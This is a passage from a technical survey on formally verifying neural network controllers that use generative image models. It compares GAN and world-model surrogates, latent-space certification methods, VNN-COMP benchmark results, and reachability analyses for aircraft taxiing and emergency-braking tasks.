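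The next table gives their fidelity results on held-out frames. The two braking GANs come from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024). Akinwande and colleagues call their own decoder a "world model".

| Task | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
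| Aircraft | Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Aircraft | World model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Aircraft | World model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | Conditional GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN with attention | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

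The world models score better in every row, with far fewer parameters on the braking tasks. Some of the advantage comes from the test setup. The colour world model received the true sun altitude of each frame, while the GANs had their latents fixed at the centre of the range. A fairer test would search each GAN's latent box for the closest match, as Katz and colleagues did. Unlike the GANs, the world models were also trained on SSIM, one of the two scores.

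With the latents fixed, the image with the lowest expected squared pixel error is the mean of all the real frames at that state, so a blurred dash scores better than a sharp one in the wrong place. A decoder with no variation could therefore score well on this test. Cai and colleagues also did not publish their training data, so we can't rule out that the braking GANs learned from scenes that look different from the test frames. The results are good evidence that small decoders can match the average scene, but much weaker evidence about whether the latent box covers the right range of scenes.

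### Sharing an encoder with the classifier

Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, avoid bounding the generator. Their method, AuditAI, starts from a generative model whose encoder e turns an image into a latent vector. They build the classifier on the same encoder, so its scores are f(x) = f_d(e(x)), where the head f_d has five fully connected layers. To certify an image x, they compute z₀ = e(x), let the latent coordinates for a property such as the angle of a face vary by up to ε, and bound only f_d.

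The calculation leaves out the generator, so the generator can be any size. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used large GANs for faces, towers, chest X-rays and 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. They also trained the head to be easy to certify, using a loss that combines its accuracy, a bound on its worst case over the latent range, and the quality of the generative model. On chest X-rays, the share of test images they could not certify for pneumonia rose from 2 per cent at ε = 0.5 to 12 per cent at ε = 1.0 and 43 per cent at ε = 2.0.

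The improvement over training against pixel changes was modest. On ImageNet, AuditAI tolerated changes 17 to 20 per cent larger in pixel distance at the same verified error. One of these comparisons is at a verified error of 0.88, where both methods certify only 12 per cent of images. The paper's introduction gives 88 per cent as the verified accuracy, but its table lists that figure as the verified error.

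The proof shows that f_d gives the same answer for every latent vector z in the box, but it leaves out both the decoder and the encoder. The deployed classifier receives images, so if someone decodes z into an image G(z) and classifies it, the encoder turns the image into e(G(z)), which need not equal z and may lie outside the box.

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) proves that a property holds for a whole network on a set of images exactly when it holds for the head on the set of latent vectors that the encoder produces from those images. To cover every foggy version of a photograph, a proof must therefore show that the encoder maps all of them into the latent box. This means bounding the encoder, which is usually a deep network with thousands of pixel inputs.

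Bharadhwaj and colleagues suggest that users encode each new image and check that its latent vector lies in the verified range. If the vector lies in the box around z₀, the classifier gives the new image the same label as z₀. But if the encoder places an X-ray with pneumonia among the healthy ones, the proof guarantees that the classifier will consistently mislabel it.

They also tested 1,000 certified tower images by changing the brightness of the pixels directly. They report that 96 could be attacked in pixel space at ε = 0.5 and 85 at ε = 1.5, and take this as a sign of robustness. Their bounding method can rule out an attack but can't confirm one, so the true numbers may be lower. If any of these attacks are real, a certificate over the latent brightness range does not guarantee robustness to brightness changes made directly to the image.

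The approach also can't be applied to an existing classifier that has its own encoder, because the classifier has to be built around the generative model from the start.

### How wide to make the latent box

When a latent variable is a physical quantity, its range determines which conditions the proof covers. For a daytime proof, a user can restrict the sun's altitude to between 30 and 90 degrees. The proof may still cover situations that can't happen in reality. Akinwande and colleagues hold the sun fixed within each training run but allow a new altitude at every step during verification, 20 times a second. The proof then covers a sun that jumps from the horizon to overhead between two frames, which is sound but makes the property harder to prove.

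If a generator's input is a noise vector, the vectors that produce images of a clear midday may be scattered across the whole latent box. No smaller box is known to contain them, so the only safe choice is the full range used in training. Geng and colleagues used the full range for their GANs, with latents between −0.8 and 0.8 on three tasks and between −0.05 and 0.05 on the braking task. They argue that this makes the set of images much larger than what the camera produces. The full box also produces images between the real cases. Because the generator is continuous, if one latent vector gives a runway with a dash and another gives one without, the vectors on the line between them must produce intermediate images, whether or not a camera could record them.

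The generator used by Katz and colleagues often produced artefacts near the edge of the latent square, so they cut the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36 per cent of the square's area. The distances from the training images to their closest generated images hardly changed.

Noise boxes can also be narrow. The grey braking GAN of Cai and colleagues has four latents, each between −0.01 and 0.01. For every cell of states, their verifier covers this whole box without splitting it. As with δ, we can't tell from these small numbers how much the images vary.

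Some methods choose the size of the latent region from people's judgement or from probability. Bharadhwaj and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of real and generated chest X-rays and asked which was real. Up to ε = 1.0, the workers were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing, and from ε = 4.0 they were right more than 70 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the specification sheet given to users should leave out verified results for such values. The workers were not radiologists, however, so an X-ray that looked real to them could still be medically implausible. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead divides the latent space of a VAE into convex polytopes and links each one to a set of control actions.

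*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses a flow, a generator that can be run backwards exactly, and builds it from piecewise affine layers that verifiers can handle. If the layers also stretch volume by the same factor everywhere, the most likely images with total probability q are exactly those the flow produces from a ball in the latent space, whose radius is the q-quantile of the norm of a random latent vector. A user can then ask for a proof over, say, the 99 per cent of images that are most likely under the trained flow.

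An exact inverse requires as many latent coordinates as pixels, so the method loses the short input that makes splitting a latent box practical. The ball also contains latent vectors that are very unlike typical draws. Abu Zaid and colleagues favour a Laplace distribution for the latents and measure a vector's size by the sum of its absolute coordinates. For a 784-pixel digit image and latents of unit scale, the ball that holds half of the probability has a radius of about 784. It therefore contains vectors with one coordinate near 784 and all others at 0, although the largest coordinate in a random draw is usually around 7. A verifier has to prove the property for the images decoded from those vectors too.

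## How large a composed network can verifiers settle?

The number of parameters in a composed network is a poor guide to what a verifier can settle. In 2025, three verifiers settled every question in a public benchmark whose composed networks have up to 68 million parameters. In 2026, a braking task whose generator has only 430,000 parameters took more than 1,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour is one GPU-hour). A proof for the braking task may have to cover 238 passes in a row through the network, while each benchmark question concerns only one pass.

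### A generator that draws a car at a requested distance

The benchmark belongs to the yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP. Feiyang Cai, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it by joining the generator and discriminator of a conditional GAN. The generator takes a requested distance and four noise values, and produces an image of the road ahead with a vehicle at that distance. The discriminator takes the image and returns a score for how real it seems and an estimate of the vehicle's distance. The images are 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. Some of the networks are convolutional and others are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches through attention layers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the networks have 500,000 to 68 million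 parameters.

The property is that the estimated distance agrees with the requested one. The requested distance and the noise values each vary over an interval, and the estimate must stay within a slightly wider interval centred on the same value as the requested distance's interval. With made-up numbers, a request between 19.9 and 20.1 metres might have to give an estimate between 19.5 and 20.5 metres. The organisers describe the input intervals only as small.

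A proof shows that the generator and discriminator are consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that the image is right. If the generator draws every vehicle too large and the discriminator has learned to estimate distances from those drawings, the property can still hold.

The benchmark had 21 instances in each year, each with one network, one property and one time limit. The rules cap the total time at six hours, or about 17 minutes per instance.

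| Tool | Proved, 2025 | Refuted, 2025 | Open, 2025 | Proved, 2026 | Refuted, 2026 | Open, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 9 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 9 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 9 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| NNV | 5 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| nnenum | 7 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| CORA | – | – | – | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| n2v | – | – | – | 0 | 6 | 15 |

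The property is false in more than half of the instances, so the benchmark tests the search for counterexamples as much as it tests proofs. Searching is easier here because there are only five inputs to vary. In 2026, NNV refuted 11 instances and proved none.

No tool settled all 21 instances in 2026. The totals do not show which network the open instance involves, or whether α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck failed on the same one. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs instead of computing bounds, and its author describes its "holds" answers as unsound. The organisers accepted nine of those answers, which means that no tool had a valid counterexample for any of the nine. The two leading tools proved eight each, so the remaining property is probably true, and the bounds were probably too loose to prove it in the time allowed. The instance may well involve a vision transformer, since attention is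 hard to bound, but a convolutional network with 64 by 64 images is also possible.

The two years are hard to compare because the benchmark's label changed from 2023 to 2026 and the competition introduced a new specification format. nnenum settled 17 instances in the first year and one in the second, a much larger drop than one would expect if the instances and their format had stayed the same.

SobolBox's scores are also a reason to be cautious about the word "proved" in such rankings. In 2025 it earned 190 of 210 points on this benchmark, ahead of nnenum and NNV, because a correct guess earns as many points as a proof. In 2026 penalties for two wrong answers left it with −110 points. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to supply proofs with their answers.

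### The taxiing aircraft

Katz and colleagues' aircraft generator, distilled into a small fully connected network, is now an easy case for verifiers. The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. The starting states run from −10 to 10 metres sideways and from −10 to 10 degrees in heading. Katz and colleagues divided this range into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 0.16 metres by 0.16 degrees. A perception network estimates the position p and heading error θ from the generated image, and the steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ. Once a verifier has bounded the steering angle for every cell, it can work out which cells the aircraft may enter next, and repeat this for later time steps.

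The competition includes a benchmark based on the same generator and controller, with two state variables and two latent numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 as inputs. Verifiers must determine whether the joined network's output stays within a margin of a given linear function of its inputs. The competition's older specification format could not relate outputs to inputs, so the benchmark's designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer and a linear layer that compares the inputs with the output.

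This benchmark has 60 instances, of which 59 hold and one fails. Six of the seven tools in the 2025 results settled all 60, and nine tools did so in 2026. The competition lists the joined network as having 203,000 parameters, fewer than the 232,000 of the generator alone. This is probably because the generator's last layer and the controller's first are both affine and can be multiplied into one smaller layer.

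### Bounding several control steps together

In a control loop, the state determines the image, the image determines the action, and the action changes the state. A verifier that bounds these one at a time loses the relations between them. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the networks return the action u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. This equals 0.5x, so it lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that first bounds u between −0.5 and 0.5, and then adds the intervals for x and u, gets −1.5 to 1.5.

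Adding the dynamics as final layers of the composed network removes this loss. Linear bounds then track how the next state depends on x through the image and the action.

A second loss occurs between steps, when the verifier encloses the reachable states in a box and starts again from that box. Take two state variables, for example an aircraft's offset and heading in suitable units, that change at each step by

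x′ = 0.7(x − y) and y′ = 0.7(x + y).

If x and y both start between −1 and 1, each lies between −1.4 and 1.4 after one step. Computing each new range from the previous box widens it by a factor of 1.4 per step, to ±28.9 after ten steps. Substituting the formulas into themselves gives x″ = −0.98y and y″ = 0.98x after two steps. The aircraft therefore weaves about the centreline and slowly settles, and the true range after ten steps is only ±0.90.

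Cai and colleagues avoid both losses by including the dynamics in the network and chaining several copies of it, so one set of bounds covers several control steps. Each extra step adds a copy of the generator and the controller, and usually more inputs, because the latent vector may change from one image to the next. Their braking task has four noise coordinates, so chaining all 238 steps would give a network with 2 + 4 × 238 = 954 inputs, far too many for splitting the input box.

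### Emergency braking

The braking task starts with a car approaching a stationary obstacle. A perception network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 image, and a controller with two ReLU layers turns that estimate and the car's true speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1. Twenty times a second, the distance d and speed v change by

d′ = d − 0.05v and v′ = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u).

The car has to stop before the distance d reaches 0. The starting states cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, divided into a grid of 100 × 100 cells. The horizon of 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, is just long enough for a car at top speed to stop without braking.

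With their grey GAN as the generator, Cai and colleagues left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells open after 374 GPU-hours. Akinwande and colleagues settled all of them in September 2026 with a procedure that applies several analyses to each cell:

1. Falsification simulates thousands of sampled states and latent vectors. One confirmed crash marks the whole cell as refuted.
2. Forward analysis bounds the states step by step. It proves a cell if the upper bound on speed falls to 0 while the lower bound on distance is still positive.
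3. If that fails, the verifier optimises the slopes of the bounding lines and cuts the cell into up to 36 smaller ones (144 for three cells).
4. Symbolic analysis chains several steps together, in the manner of Cai and colleagues.
5. Backward analysis starts from the crash and encloses all the states that could lead to it. If the forward bounds at some step lie outside that region, the car can no longer crash and the forward analysis need not continue.

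The table gives the number of cells each analysis settled. The last column is for the small colour generator whose only latent coordinate is the sun's altitude.

| | Earlier method, grey GAN | New procedure, grey GAN | New procedure, colour generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |
| Refuted by falsification | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Proved by forward analysis | – | 2,208 | 305 |
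| Proved after optimising and cutting | – | 551 | 156 |
| Proved by symbolic analysis | – | 3 | 0 |
| Proved by backward analysis | – | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| All proofs | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Open | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |

Of the 3,868 previously open cells, 3,867 turned out to be safe and one unsafe, so almost all of the earlier uncertainty came from loose bounds. Akinwande and colleagues used about 1,030 of their 1,043 GPU-hours on these cells, an average of 16 minutes per cell, and under 10 hours on the 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had already proved. The new runs used H100 GPUs and the earlier hardware is unknown, so the 374 and 1,043 hours are not directly comparable.

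Symbolic analysis settled only three cells, and Akinwande and colleagues say they don't yet know why. They do not claim soundness against rounding errors in the bounding library, which uses 32-bit arithmetic.

### Cells that need no image

The published constants are enough to estimate how many cells depend on the images at all. With the brakes off, the car still slows by 2.53 metres per second every second and stops within about v²/5.06 metres, which is 20 metres from a speed of 10 metres per second. Full braking shortens this to v²/15.86, or about 6 metres. One can calculate both stopping distances from each cell's highest speed and compare them with its shortest distance.

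With a small correction for the length of the time steps, the car stops in time from about 3,775 cells whatever the controller does. About 3,310 others contain states from which even full braking fails. Safety depends on the images and the networks in only about 2,900 cells.

The 3,775 cells in which the car needs no brakes almost exactly match the 3,774 that backward analysis proved with the grey GAN, which include every cell that Cai and colleagues had proved. The earlier method therefore seems to have proved safety only where the car could coast to a stop, for which any command between 0 and 1 is good enough. Only the new procedure's other 2,762 proofs depend on the generator's output.

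The same estimate makes the colour result look weaker. Akinwande and colleagues report settling over 80 per cent of the state space. If their 4,677 proofs include all the coasting cells, only about 900 of them concern cells where the images matter, and the 1,825 open cells make up nearly two-thirds of all such cells. All but three of the open cells are still unanalysed, so the gap is mostly a matter of computing time. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in all, because the last 20 per cent of cells in the grey version took 880 of the 1,043 hours.

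### The cost of attention

For the colour version of the task, Akinwande and colleagues used their own small generator instead of the attention GAN that did not fit in GPU memory. They also replaced the attention-based perception network in the released benchmark with a convolutional one. To measure the effect of attention, they ran three perception networks behind the same small colour generator for about 10 GPU-hours each. All three runs started from the same 100 cells, at distances of 10.8 to 16.8 metres and speeds of 8.7 to 11.7 metres per second, where the car generally has to brake.

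| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved | Mean distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, released size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

At equal size and accuracy, attention roughly doubled the time per proved cell, from 5 to 11 minutes. The released network took nearly an hour per cell, but its distance estimates were more than twice as accurate. An engineer would want to deploy that network, which is the hardest of the three to verify. The times are approximate because up to three processes shared one GPU.

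### Decoders that receive noisy radio symbols

The networks described so far have at most four latent coordinates per image. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* bounds a decoder with up to 512. In this kind of radio system, an encoder turns a photograph into a list of complex numbers, a transmitter sends them as radio symbols, and a decoder reconstructs the photograph from what arrives. Noise shifts every symbol, so the received symbols lie in a latent box around the transmitted ones. No classifier follows the decoder, so the paper bounds the average absolute pixel error between the reconstruction and the original image over the whole box.

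The box narrows as the signal-to-noise ratio rises. The paper extends it three standard deviations either way, for example, which gives ±0.67 per coordinate at 10 decibels and ±0.067 at 30, for symbols with an average power of 1. Three standard deviations cover 99.7 per cent of the noise in one coordinate, but only about a quarter of noise draws fall inside the box in all 512 coordinates.

After ordinary training, linear bounds were useful only for the two smaller of the three decoders, and only when the noise was weak. Pixels lie between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 on the average error is useless. The smallest decoder, with 64 latent coordinates, had a bound of 1.23 at 10 decibels and 0.10 at 30. The bound for the largest decoder stayed above 1 at every noise level tested.

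The researchers then fine-tuned the decoders with a penalty on how much a change in the input can change the output, computed by multiplying together the same measure for each layer. In the largest decoder, this product fell from 215.6 to 25.5, and the certified error at 30 decibels fell to 0.08. The penalty lowered image quality by about 2 decibels.

The radio channel can also rotate all the symbols by the same unknown angle. A plain latent box treats the rotation as a separate uncertainty in each of the 512 coordinates, so it widens in all of them. The paper adds a linear layer in front of the decoder that computes the rotated symbols from two numbers describing the shared rotation. This preserves the dependence between symbols, just as passing bounds through a generator preserves the dependence between pixels. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, the layer lowered the small decoder's median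 bound at 20 decibels from about 0.52 to 0.33, close to the 0.32 it had without rotation.

Verification of the largest decoder covered 350 combinations of image, noise level and error limit. With the penalty and a plain box, 19 were certified. Adding the rotation layer raised this to 192. Without the penalty, none were certified, with or without the rotation layer. Each bound took about a tenth of a second. The error limits ran from 0.25 to 0.40, which is lenient, since a blank mid-grey picture has an average error of at most 0.5 against any photograph. In a test with real radios, the worst error over 300 transmissions of ten images was 0.082, below the largest certified bound of 0.128.

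### Sizes side by side

| Network | Parameters | Pixel values | Latent coordinates | Other inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing generator with controller | 203,000 | 128 | 2 | 2 | All 60 instances settled |
| Car generator with discriminator, 2025 | 500,000 to 68 million | 32×32 or 64×64 images | 4 | 1 | All 21 instances settled |
| Braking loop, grey GAN | 430,000 in the generator | 1,024 | 4 per step | 2 | All 10,000 cells settled |
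| Braking loop, small colour generator | 29,000 in the generator | 3,072 | 1 per step | 2 | 8,175 of 10,000 cells settled |
| Radio decoder | 7,700 to 143,000 | 3,072 | 64 to 512 | up to 2 | Error bounds, some of them useful |

The largest networks in the table were tested on the narrowest questions. The competition totals also do not show whether the tools proved or refuted the property for the 68-million-parameter network, and refuting it takes only one input that violates it. The grey braking generator is no larger than the smallest of the competition's car networks, and its noise coordinates vary by only ±0.01, but the verifier has to carry its errors through many steps.

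The learned-shift experiments of Wu and colleagues covered eight latent coordinates with δ up to 0.5, but on digits the generator and classifier together had fewer than 600 hidden ReLUs. Geng and colleagues reached images of 96 by 96 pixels and about 31,000 ReLUs, but without a latent vector. None of these tests combined a generator of at least a million parameters with a latent box as wide as Wu and colleagues' and with as many coordinates.
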